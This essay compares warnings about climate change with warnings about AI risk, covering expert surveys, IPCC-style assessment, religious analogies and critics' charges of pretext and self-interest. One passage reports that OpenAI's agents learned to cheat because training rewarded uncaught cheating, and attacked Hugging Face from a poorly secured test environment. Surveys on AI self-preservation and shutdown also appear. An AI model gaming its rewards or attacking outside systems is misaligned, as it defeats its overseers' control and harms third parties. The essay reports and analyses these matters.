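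Cass thinks climate change is less worrying than most of them. It takes many steps to get from a warmer planet to a collapsed civilisation, and people can intervene at each one. Warming is also slow enough for people to adapt. Losing half the world's farming capacity over 50 years would mean shifting 1 per cent a year, and farm output had tripled in the previous 50 years. In the most pessimistic of three economic models that the Obama administration used, the world economy in 2100 is 6.5 times its 2015 size with climate change and 6.7 times without it.

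Critics attacked the economic part of Cass's argument. Michael Mann, a climate scientist, replied that one might "objectively" call the effects of unchecked warming catastrophic. Cass answered that science describes physical effects, and that whether they amount to a catastrophe is an economic and social judgement. *Adding Economic Catastrophism to Climate Catastrophism Does Not Help* quotes another critic, who objected that economic projections are much less reliable than climate ones. Cass's answer to Mann is right, but it makes this second objection more serious, because his own reassurance depends on economic projections.

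In September 2026 Cass applied the argument to AI in an essay for Commonplace magazine. *How to Worry About AI* (Welborn, 2026) excerpted the essay on the website HotAir. Cass sees the climate debate of 2015 repeating, with demands for regulation and global coordination, distrust of China, a papal encyclical and Donald Trump calling the danger a hoax. He says neither danger is a hoax. He wants a pragmatic approach between panic and complacency, so that people can "muddle through, as we typically do". He admits that he may just have a habit of explaining away every predicted cataclysm, which would serve him badly if one were coming.

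His 2017 essay gives him good reason to worry about that. In it he wrote that technological threats generally have the shortest chains of causes, that most worrying problems could sweep the globe in months, days or even minutes, and that adapting to them would be "either impossible or else futile". He also cited a 2008 survey in which participants at an Oxford conference gave superintelligent AI at least a 2 per cent chance of wiping out humanity by 2100. The organisers had not listed climate change as an option. So most of his reasons for staying calm about the climate don't carry over to AI. If superhuman AI is possible and could arrive quickly, it ranks well above climate change by his own test.

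Another part of his method, checking each step between the technology and the disaster, applies better to AI. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental doom, does this for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They argue that OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating that nobody caught. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and huge computing budgets in a poorly secured test environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. The two critics see no sign that a machine acted by its own will, and they recommend better safeguards and more attention to how people could misuse AI.

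But the argument for loss of control doesn't require volition. It rests on the claim that training can produce behaviour that engineers did not intend, and the two critics' account of the attack is an example. They are more convincing when they say that extinction is the wrong standard. They discuss a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, and a government should want to prevent it even if it would not cause extinction.

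### A failure of agreement

Governments responded to the climate warnings of 1988 by setting up the IPCC that year and signing a climate treaty in 1992, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. This supports Schliesser, who blames the failure on disagreement over who should pay, what kind of society people want and how much risk they will accept.

Better science can't settle questions like these. Schliesser contrasts them with an eighteenth-century fear that the solar system was unstable and the planets might collide. That fear faded after mathematicians found the system more stable than people had thought. Schliesser doubts that any discovery could do the same for fears about climate change or AI.

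He then argues that aligning AI with what people want assumes that people agree on what they want, and he thinks the lack of such agreement is a main reason the climate movement has failed so far. He concedes that the argument is partly a pun on "alignment". Breakthrough Journal's two critics similarly point out that armies are building AI weapons to kill people, even though a rule that AI must never kill people sounds uncontroversial.

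Schliesser's parallel is stronger for slowing AI than for deciding what it should value. Researchers can fairly reply that an engineer who only wants a system people can switch off doesn't have to settle what a good society looks like, and almost everyone wants an off switch. But almost everyone wants a stable climate too, and agreeing on that goal did not settle who would bear the cost of reaching it. For AI, the cost comes from slowing down. A country that gives up coal pays the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. Likewise, an AI company that stops gives up its profits, and if its rivals carry on, it isn't much safer either.

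One reason to expect AI negotiations to be easier than climate negotiations is that fewer parties have to agree. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, whereas only a handful of companies build the most powerful AI systems. But those companies are rich and influential, and Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) argues that managing the risks will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power.

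Schliesser complains that people who worry about AI show little curiosity about why the climate movement failed, so he is not optimistic that they will manage the danger well. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, meanwhile, describes a left that mostly mocks or ignores advanced AI, with Senator Bernie Sanders as a prominent exception. Many of the people with the most experience of climate campaigning are therefore missing from the debate about AI.

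### How far does the comparison hold?

| | Climate change | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurable quantity | Carbon dioxide in the air, and temperature | Computing power and test scores, which don't measure danger |
| Expert agreement | Near-unanimous on the cause of warming, divided on collapse | Divided on most steps of the argument |
| Speed | Decades to centuries | Disputed, but possibly very fast |
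| Reversibility | Carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, but every cut still helps | Companies can switch systems off today, but a loss of control could be permanent |
| Who profits | Fossil-fuel firms, and everyone who uses cheap energy | AI firms, their investors and their customers |
| Who warns | Mostly scientists and campaigners outside the industry | Scientists and campaigners, and also the heads of AI firms |

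A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from, and scientists can estimate how much, so governments can set a target in tonnes and check whether they have met it. AI risk has no comparable unit. Nobody can say how much danger another thousand chips will add, so a treaty that limited computing power would be using it as a rough proxy for danger. This difference weakens a comparison made by Cass, who opposes putting a "social cost" on carbon and suggests that doing so makes no more sense than calculating a "social cost of computing power".

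People also disagree about whether the future danger is the same kind of thing as today's harm. The economist Daron Acemoglu listed the damage that AI already does and concluded that people should stop worrying about superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* compares this to saying that because climate change is causing wildfires now, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. One reader, quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, objected that future warming is present warming sped up, whereas today's narrow AI may never lead to superintelligence. He is right that the AI forecast needs an extra step, but the comparison still works against Acemoglu because harm today is not evidence against a different harm later.

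The difference in reversibility affects when action is worth taking. Climate damage builds up gradually, so cutting emissions late is worse than cutting them early but much better than never cutting them. If people lost control of a superhuman AI system, acting afterwards might achieve nothing. They would also have had less chance than with climate change to learn from smaller disasters beforehand.

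Climate change and AI risk differ most sharply in who gives the warning. Fossil-fuel companies spent decades disputing the danger of their products, while the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement but continued developing AI. The Center for AI Safety noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies supported the idea, according to The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*. The article also advises caution about claims from a company preparing to go public.

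Climate campaigners won support by showing that oil companies had understood the science while casting doubt on it in public. That tactic is much less useful against an AI company whose chief executive publishes his fears about the technology. Campaigners can ask why he keeps developing it, and the usual answer is that others would build it anyway.

### How divided are AI experts?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

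| Statement | Share who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

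The 77 per cent and the 43 per cent add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone can think a risk deserves attention and also that people exaggerate it. Campaigners who cite only the first figure, or sceptics who cite only the second, give a misleading picture.

Respondents split into two groups, one seeing AI as a tool that its users control and the other as an agent that might escape control. Safety researchers mostly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, giving it an average of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics gave it 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. About 63 per cent of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least worried people tended to know the least about such ideas.

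Field compares scepticism about AI risk to the scepticism that delayed climate policy, and suggests that more knowledge of the arguments would help. The evidence for this suggestion is weak. People who find the arguments convincing are more likely to study them, so concern could lead to knowledge rather than the other way round. Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that Field belonged to. The comparison is also unfair to sceptics of AI risk, because they doubt a forecast about machines that don't exist yet, while many climate sceptics rejected measurements.

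Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The panel estimated that, without new safeguards, the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years was above 10 per cent for 18 of 24 risks. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5 per cent.

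The threshold for catastrophe behind these figures was fairly low. It included a million deaths, $100 billion of financial loss (less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina), or severe harm to democracy or privacy across a whole civilisation. The researchers acknowledge that these outcomes are not equally bad and that experts may have had different ones in mind. The study therefore shows that many specialists expect serious trouble soon, but not how many expect extinction. It also supports Schliesser's emphasis on politics, because the panel rated competition between developers as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities.

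Climate scientists agree far more closely, at least on the cause of recent warming. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues checked the abstracts of nearly 12,000 climate papers, and 97 per cent of those that took a position on the cause attributed the warming to people. But that figure doesn't measure agreement on whether warming could end civilisation, on which Kemp's group and Burgess's group disagree sharply. So the consensus on the cause of warming, set against the dispute over extinction from AI, doesn't show that climate collapse is the better-established danger.

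### Borrowing the climate panel's model

Governments have tried to copy the IPCC, which helped to establish the scientific consensus on climate change. The IPCC reviews published research rather than doing its own, and it reports to governments on how strong the evidence is without telling them which policies to adopt. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments agreed to support something similar for AI. This led to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which published its first full edition in January 2025. It also reviews existing research and leaves policy to governments, and about 30 countries nominated experts to advise its writers.

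Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow and can soften the wording, but they can't easily disown what they have approved. The AI report's writers have the final say over their text and can publish about once a year, while a full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. But no government has to endorse what the AI report says.

Researchers who assess AI risk also have less evidence to work with than climate scientists. Climate scientists can use public measurements that go back more than a century, whereas much of the evidence about the newest AI systems belongs to the companies that built them. The IPCC estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C. The AI report gives no comparable range for loss of control, and Saeri and colleagues describe the report as a catalogue of threats, from biased algorithms to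 loss of control.

Even a perfect copy of the IPCC for AI would not solve Schliesser's problem. The IPCC persuaded almost every government that people are warming the planet, but those governments still argue about who should cut emissions and who should pay.

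## Why do critics make the same complaints about both warnings?

Many critics reject warnings about AI risk, and their complaints closely follow older ones about climate change warnings. They say the warnings are religion presented as science, that they are a pretext for control, and that the people who spread them gain from doing so.

### How the comparison with religion began

Environmentalists and believers linked environmentalism to religion before climate sceptics did. In 1967 the historian Lynn White argued that Christianity had taught people to exploit nature and was largely to blame for the damage. He thought the remedy had to be religious too, and suggested Saint Francis as a model. The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, describes the reaction. Christian writers accused environmentalists of reviving paganism, and the Jesuit magazine America called the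 movement "an American heresy". The left-wing radical Murray Bookchin thought capitalism was destroying the planet and that prayers and good vibes would not stop it.

The novelist Michael Crichton used the comparison with religion to attack climate science. In his 2003 speech *Remarks to the Commonwealth Club*, he called environmentalism "the religion of choice for urban atheists". He said it had an Eden in unspoiled nature, a fall into pollution, a judgment day and a salvation called sustainability. Crichton believed that a society that gives up religion invents another one, and that facts can't dislodge it. Three months later, a writer at History News Network complained that the speech treated environmentalists as "religious airheads, just like Christians".

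Some people who make the comparison with religion are not hostile. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who doubted that warming would do much harm, wrote in 2008 that environmentalism was a worldwide secular religion whose ethics were sound. Mike Hulme, a British climate scientist, found four biblical "myths" in how people talk about the climate. He uses "myth" to mean a story that carries assumptions about how to live, not a falsehood. *Why We Disagree About Climate Change* (Rorotoko, 2009) connects the myth of Eden with nostalgia for a simpler age and the myth of Apocalypse with constant worry about the future. Hulme hoped readers would see some truth in all four.

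The French philosopher Pascal Bruckner is much harsher. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *End of the World — or Decline of the West?*, he argues in *The Fanaticism of the Apocalypse* that, without the science, stories of environmental catastrophe have the same structure as the Christian apocalypse. The article illustrates the theme of a fall from grace with a 1974 line by Bookchin about healing humanity's ancient split with nature, which makes him an example of the green spirituality he despised. Amelia Sharman objected in *Book Review* (2013) that Bruckner ignores the large body of research on the harm warming does.

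In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian forms of apocalypticism, the belief that the present order will soon end in a decisive catastrophe or transformation. He found three shared elements: a feeling of not belonging in the world as it is, a longing for a heavenly new one, and an expectation that people will receive purified bodies to live in it. He later told AI and Faith that the closest match was the Protestant Christianity of "rapture ready" parts of America.

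But Geraci's main subjects, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, were enthusiasts who looked forward to a time when people could move their minds into machines and live for ever. Critics later applied the comparison to people who fear that machines will kill everyone. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote, in an essay published by his firm, a16z, that AI risk had "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". Millenarians expect an upheaval followed by a perfected world.

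### Dates, guilt and heretics

The classic prophecy with a date attached came from William Miller, an American Baptist preacher who calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in "about 1843". His followers finally conceded error on 22 October 1844, a day that became known as the Great Disappointment (Claremont Review of Books, 2025). Critics hear the same kind of prophecy in the claim, used to advertise Al Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*, that humanity had "just ten years to avert a major catastrophe". On AI, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building it believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

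Miller expected the world to end whatever anybody did, while the film set a deadline for preventing something. Coxon's sentence also differs from Miller's prediction, because the word "could" makes it harder to refute. If everyone is still alive in 2030, that won't prove there was never any danger. Andreessen complains that he has asked what would falsify the case for AI risk and heard little except "You can't prove it won't happen!"

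Crichton compared environmentalists to a man with a placard announcing the end of the world, who changes the date when the day passes. His evidence was mostly about food, oil and species rather than warming. For example, he cited the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast that 60 million Americans would starve in the 1980s. On climate, critics often cite Gore's statement in December 2009 that some models gave a 75 per cent chance that the Arctic would be free of ice for part of the summer within five to seven years. The Arctic still had summer ice when the seven years ended in 2016.

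Fewer AI warnings than climate warnings have missed their predicted dates, because most AI warnings that give dates are recent. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball points instead to repetition, saying that Coxon said nothing that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had not already said in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The comparison to the man with the placard fails when a forecaster changes the date for a good reason. Crichton mocked the fall in forecasts of world population from 20 billion to 9 billion, but forecasters lowered them because birth rates had dropped, as they should have. His own claim that Antarctica's ice was increasing also needed revising, since satellites have since shown that the continent is losing ice.

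Critics also find the language of sin in these warnings. *Sinning Against The Earth* (2013), an excerpt from Bruckner's book published by The Dish, calls the carbon footprint the "gaseous equivalent of Original Sin", a stain we leave just by existing and breathing. Breathing is a poor example, since the carbon we exhale comes from food, and plants had recently taken it from the air. The rest of the footprint depends on what a person does, and anyone can estimate it, whereas original sin falls equally on everybody from birth. The history also fits poorly with Bruckner's comparison. *Ecology and guilt* notes that political ecology first appeared in the 1970s among left-wing libertarians who were attacking guilt of every kind.

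In AI the guilt belongs to a few inventors rather than to everyone. Andreessen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's regrets about the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." Andreessen thinks AI researchers who warn about their own work are boasting in the same way. That may be true of some of them, but an inventor with real regrets would find it hard to express them without sounding boastful.

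Critics of both warnings say the people giving them claim, like prophets, to see what others can't. In City Journal's *Apocalyptic Daze*, Bruckner says of environmental writers that "they alone see clearly while others vegetate in the darkness". Ball makes a similar charge against Silicon Valley, which he says has spread a myth of super-smart men whose creations are beyond most people's understanding. The charge fits AI better than climate, because much of the evidence about the newest AI systems is private, while thousands of climate scientists publish their measurements and nearly all agree on the cause of warming.

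Renunciation is easiest to find in environmentalism. Crichton compared organic food to a communion wafer, and The New Atlantis compares carbon offsets, which people buy to cancel out their emissions, to the indulgences the medieval Church sold to sinners. The Washington Examiner's *Mere Ecologism* credits Bruckner with noticing that environmentalism resembles a monastic discipline of humility and repentance. Bruckner also makes the practical objection that checking tyre pressures, as Gore's film recommended, will not avert a planetary disaster. He is right about that, but large climate programmes mostly replace coal with other sources of power rather than relying on people to give up electricity.

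On AI, renunciation usually means a pause or a ban. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new data centres until safeguards are in place. This would stop companies from building them but require little of anyone else. Campaigners against superhuman AI can use a chatbot every day without looking hypocritical, unlike climate campaigners who fly to conferences.

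Critics who say that climate campaigners treat dissenters as heretics can cite many examples. Opponents called Dyson "a pompous twit" and "a cesspool of misinformation". The columnist Ellen Goodman wrote that people who deny global warming were "now on a par with Holocaust deniers". She was accusing them of rejecting documented facts rather than defying a doctrine, but she still shamed them instead of answering them.

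This is less common among people worried about AI, and the harshest religious language in that debate has come from people who oppose the warnings. Andreessen, for example, places AI risk in a Californian tradition of cults that includes the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family.

### Does anyone get saved?

Crichton and Bruckner disagree about whether environmentalism offers salvation. Crichton said it does, in the form of sustainability. Bruckner thinks it offers none, which makes it bleaker than Christianity. He writes that the Christian apocalypse promised God's kingdom, while today's "has nothing to offer".

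Bruckner seems closer to the truth. If climate policy succeeds completely, the planet will be about as liveable as it was for people's grandparents, perhaps with cleaner air. A book extract in ThePrint points out that in Jewish and Christian thought, the end of this world comes before a new and better one. Hollywood disaster films aren't strictly apocalyptic, it argues, because they stop at the destruction. By that standard, most climate warnings aren't apocalyptic either.

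Writing about AI often promises a paradise. Ruby Thelot sets out the full parallel in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the US-based Social Science Research Council.

| Stage | Religious version | AI version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soiled state | A corrupt and disappointing world | Imperfect bodies and limited minds |
| Prophecy | A warning that a great event is coming | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
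| Tribulation | War, famine and collapse | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| Existential risk | Good and evil meet, with survival at stake | A superintelligence with the wrong goals could end humanity |
| Intervention | God or a saviour rescues the faithful | Researchers solve the alignment problem |
| Utopia | A perfected world | Abundance, life on other planets and digital minds |

Thelot concludes that the warnings are more interesting as expressions of ancient anxieties than as a guide to policy. But the right-hand column combines the beliefs of different people. The ideas about mortal bodies and digital minds come from optimists such as Kurzweil, while the warning of extinction comes from people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are trying to keep the world going as it is. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the researchers do not save the world in time.

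The whole column fits some people, notably heads of AI companies who say that their technology could kill everyone and that it will bring abundance if they get it right. Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, writes in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* that religious prophecies spare some people if they are faithful, and AI prophecies do so if developers align the machines with human values. A preacher treats this condition as a reason to repent, but a company can treat it as a reason to build the machine first.

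Thelot also argues that only people who could pay would be saved, by uploading their minds or leaving the planet, and notes that today's AI systems already misidentify black and brown faces and screen out disabled job applicants. This complaint has no close parallel in climate writing, where critics rarely accuse campaigners of planning a paradise for themselves.

### The critics who join the two warnings

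In *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (May 2026), a columnist for the Spectator, a conservative British magazine, argued that AI had inherited the audience for climate alarm. The column reviews *Chasing Utopia*, a documentary about Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive whom it calls the Al Gore of AI. The columnist wrote that demand for climate alarmism had collapsed and even Greta Thunberg had moved on to Palestine, so new prophets had arrived, with Big Tech replacing Big Oil as the villain.

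The timing doesn't fit that account. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, when Thunberg was eleven, and Geoffrey Hinton was never a career climate campaigner. Later events also count against the columnist's argument for trusting companies. He thought they would be careful without new rules because a rogue chatbot that escaped from a laboratory would destroy its maker's business. But OpenAI stayed in business after its agents attacked Hugging Face two months later.

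The Dossier, an American newsletter, says both warnings follow the same script. In its account, advocates prophesy catastrophe and then demand sweeping government action, and their demands grow louder as the catastrophe fails to arrive on time. Besides Bill McKibben, its examples of the overlap are the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has warned of both ecological collapse and AI, and the Doomsday Clock. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, citing AI alongside climate change and nuclear war.

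The Dossier accuses "the same prophets" of selling both warnings, but its only examples are two writers and a magazine. Schliesser finds the two groups almost completely separate. The Dossier's main evidence also concerns jobs. It cites researchers at Yale who found a mostly stable labour market, and it says that this refutes the AI alarm because the alarm is "testable right now". A few paragraphs later it calls the same prophecy unfalsifiable. These two claims contradict each other, and neither has much to do with extinction, since unemployment figures can't show whether people will keep control of a superhuman system.

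Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analytics company Palantir, links both warnings to the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world before Christ returns. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures on the subject at the Commonwealth Club, where Crichton had given his speech 22 years earlier. The Washington Post obtained recordings, and the news agency AFP reported their contents in *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025). Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer", meaning Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, quotes a passage from the second lecture in which Thiel adds Bostrom and calls all three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government.

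None of the three is trying to stop all science. Yudkowsky wants to stop superhuman AI, and Thunberg's best-known demand is that politicians listen to scientists. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a more careful version of Thiel's argument, which he and Sam Wolfe published in the religious magazine First Things in 2026. In this version, the Antichrist is a kindly administrator who promises peace and safety and uses climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify ever wider powers. Activists unknowingly help him by campaigning for worldwide treaties. He is modelled on the Antichrist in a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, who is a charming humanitarian.

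Crichton complained that environmentalists had a religion. Thiel makes a religious argument himself, in which climate and AI campaigners prepare the way for the Antichrist. Lichtenberg points out that this makes compromise impossible, because nobody can discuss the details of a carbon price with people who think it serves the Antichrist. Thiel's theory can also be applied to his own work. Ross Douthat, a newspaper columnist, suggested to him that the Antichrist might make good use of surveillance technology from Palantir, which Thiel co-founded.

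### Is the warning a pretext for control?

Thiel's fear, apart from its theology, is common. A threat to everyone can justify powers that people would otherwise refuse to grant, and those powers may outlast the threat. The Dossier says of both warnings that "the remedy is always centralized control over society".

Some evidence supports this worry. Fear of overpopulation helped governments justify forced sterilisation, and climate change has inspired similar ideas. A professor writing in an Australian medical journal proposed a $5,000 carbon charge on every birth. Yves Cochet, a French Green politician, suggested penalties for couples who conceive a third child. On AI, critics point to a 2023 essay in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce an international ban.

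These proposals show what some people would accept in an emergency. Governments have agreed to much milder measures. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The call for international action also has an innocent explanation, since carbon dioxide released in one country warms all the others, and an AI system that escaped from its makers would not be confined to one country.

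Calling a warning a pretext is also a more specific charge than calling a policy bad, because it means that the person wanted the power first and found the danger afterwards. This is plausible for some climate politics. Evo Morales, then president of Bolivia, had opposed capitalism for years when he declared in 2009 that either capitalism or Mother Earth must die. The charge is much less plausible for the best-known people who warn about AI. Yudkowsky set out as a young man to build a superhuman AI, and Hinton spent his career making the technology work. Both came to want restrictions on AI only later.

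Some critics accept that AI needs policing but deny that governments need new powers to do it. Michael Lind, in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), notes that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, had both said within days of each other that existing law already covers dangerous AI. He takes them to agree that existing law, with modifications, is enough. Khan went further, writing that "we can and must pursue any new efforts" as well. A more basic limit of existing law is that prosecutors usually charge a company after its product has hurt somebody, which works for fraud but would be too late to prevent extinction.

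Some critics who say the warnings are about control may doubt the problem because they dislike the proposed remedy, a tendency called solution aversion. Conversely, wanting strong international government can make a person more willing to believe in a global danger.

### Who gains from the alarm?

Andreessen's essay popularised the economics phrase "Baptists and Bootleggers" in the AI debate. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal liquor at a high price. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Andreessen uses "Baptists" for people who spread the panic about AI and "Bootleggers" for those who take advantage of it. He says the Bootleggers usually win. His example is the American banking law of 2010, which politicians presented as a cure for banks that were "too big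 to fail", though the same banks are now much larger.

There is a serious argument that a large AI company may welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. The large company can afford a department of lawyers to deal with new rules, but a start-up can't. The Spectator makes the same point.

Andreessen then stretches the term "bootlegger" to cover anyone paid to study AI risk. But bootleggers profit from a ban, whereas researchers' grants depend on people staying worried, so a law that removed the danger might end their funding. Researchers may well exaggerate the danger to keep that funding, but that is a different problem, shared by every field that studies something harmful, including cancer research.

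Critics who question the motives of people giving these warnings face the same complaint about their own. The newsletter Disconnect replied that Andreessen's firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency and was now telling a new story about AI. Lichtenberg similarly says that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who might restrict Thiel's investments. When climate sceptics say that scientists want grants, their opponents point to money from oil companies. Andreessen concedes that "it isn't sufficient" to identify the actors and question their motives, and that critics also need to answer the arguments on their merits.

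On the left, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* that talk of extinction advertises AI, because a machine powerful enough to end the world seems worth investing in. They name Elon Musk and Sam Altman among those who benefit, and sum up the pattern as "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". They accept that some people who sign warnings are sincere, but separately object that the warnings distract from present harms. Johnson, who discusses the book for Religion News Service, adds an odd supporting example, a Super Bowl advertisement in which Amazon's Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways. The advertisement was presumably meant to make viewers want the product.

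Ball extends this to the whole debate. He argues that the industry has set the debate's terms by cultivating an image of genius and presenting technical progress as a law of nature, and that journalists then treat the people who build AI as the natural authorities on whether it will kill us. He was dismayed by how little anyone had questioned the source of the claims made by Coxon and by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon.

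Some of the people who warn about AI have resigned from AI companies, which makes their warnings harder to dismiss as advertising. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Coxon left Anthropic while accusing it of gambling with people's lives. Resigning may bring attention, but people are unlikely to give up their jobs to advertise a former employer's product. Ball could answer that someone can sincerely believe a story his industry taught him, and he does say that the tech giants now seem to believe their own myth. That is a better argument than the one about advertising, but it no longer accuses anyone of self-interest.

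Andreessen and Bender also can't both be right about the main effect of the warnings. He thinks they will lead to rules that hold AI back, while she thinks they help companies sell it. If Bender were right, Andreessen, who invests in AI, should welcome the warnings, but he wrote thousands of words trying to discredit them. Some warnings may still help sell AI, especially when a chief executive warns that only his own careful company can be trusted with it.

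The hype charge has no real equivalent for climate change, because oil companies have never tried to sell petrol by saying that it might destroy civilisation. The climate version is about jobs and standing. The Spectator's columnist applies it to both issues, arguing that more regulation means more committees, institutes and think tanks, and so more posts for the kind of people who demanded it.

Critics on the left and right both distrust people who announce disasters, but they worry about different beneficiaries. Thiel, Andreessen and the Spectator fear that governments and officials will gain power, while Bender, Hanna and Thelot fear that technology companies will. Bookchin's complaint about green spirituality was also about corporate power, since he thought that rituals left capitalism unchallenged.

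### Why the two warnings invite the same complaints

People who warn about climate collapse or AI lack the advantages of an engineer who tells a town council that a bridge will collapse unless it closes the bridge for a month. The councillors may grumble, but they won't call her a prophet, because bridges have collapsed before, a month's closure is a small disruption, and a second engineer can check her work.

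No industrial civilisation has lived through 3°C of warming, and nobody has built a superhuman AI. Campaigners can't point to a precedent, so they have to describe a future, and the most familiar accounts of the world's end in Western countries are biblical. If people act and nothing terrible happens, campaigners will say they prevented a disaster and sceptics will say there was never going to be one. Someone who really had prevented a disaster would give the same answer as the campaigners, though the Dossier treats that answer as a trick.

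Acting on either warning also requires sacrifices before the benefits arrive. A government has to rebuild its energy system now to protect people who will mostly live later, and a country that slows down AI gives up medicines and profits it could have had soon. Asking for such sacrifices can easily sound like preaching. Since many people won't make them voluntarily, the request usually comes with a law, which leads critics to complain about control.

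Finally, hardly anyone can check the claims personally. A voter can't measure ocean heat or inspect the inside of an AI model, so she has to decide whom to believe. She can judge the experts' salaries, manners and past mistakes much more easily than their data, which is why arguments about motives and failed predictions take up a large part of both debates.

Crichton sensibly suggested addressing this problem by paying more than one group to do the same research. This has worked for the temperature record, where several independent teams have measured the warming and closely agree. It would also help with tests of how today's AI systems behave, but a second team estimating the chance of extinction could only add another opinion.

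## Does resembling a religious prophecy make a warning less credible?

People have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years, and so far they have all been wrong. Warnings about climate change and AI resemble those predictions in several ways, so a sceptic may say we should trust these warnings less, even before looking at the details.

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about industry and society, makes a good case for this in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. He relies on failed predictions about technology rather than ancient prophets. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. After 1945 people feared that nuclear fallout would poison the whole planet, and in the 1980s they feared that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population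 Bomb* (1968) forecast mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) added exhausted mines and deadly pollution to the forecast, and fears about global warming and AI came next.

Landau-Taylor sees the same pattern each time. Researchers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then argue, on much weaker grounds, that it could happen within a decade or two, and campaigners and journalists drop the caveats. The public waits 20 or 30 years and loses interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument. He thinks the mistake is going from "possible" to "soon". He also says people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction on its merits.

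His list treats partly correct forecasts as failures. Baldwin was wrong about European civilisation but right that bombers would devastate cities, which Landau-Taylor credits forecasters of the time with predicting. The Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people. Someone who ignored Baldwin because civilisation always survives would have missed a correct warning about the bombing of cities such as London and Dresden.

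Some people apply the argument to AI but not to climate change. They say climate scientists have a sound method and a record of accurate forecasts, and only expect known causes to keep having known effects. People who warn about AI, by contrast, expect a sudden break with all earlier history, ending in extinction or paradise, and AI researchers have often promised more than they delivered.

One reply is that environmentalism has an apocalyptic streak too. Another is that the criticism compares the best climate forecasts with the worst AI forecasts. Many forecasts of warming and of AI progress have come true, but neither climate collapse nor extinction from AI has happened. It would be fairer to compare forecasts of temperature with forecasts of what AI can do, and forecasts of the two catastrophes with each other.

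### How much does the resemblance tell us?

Suppose, for illustration, that you would give a warning a 10 per cent chance of being true if you knew nothing about its style. Out of 1,000 such warnings, you would expect 100 to be true and 900 to be false. You then learn that the warning sounds like a prophecy. How far your estimate should fall depends on how often true warnings sound that way compared with false ones.

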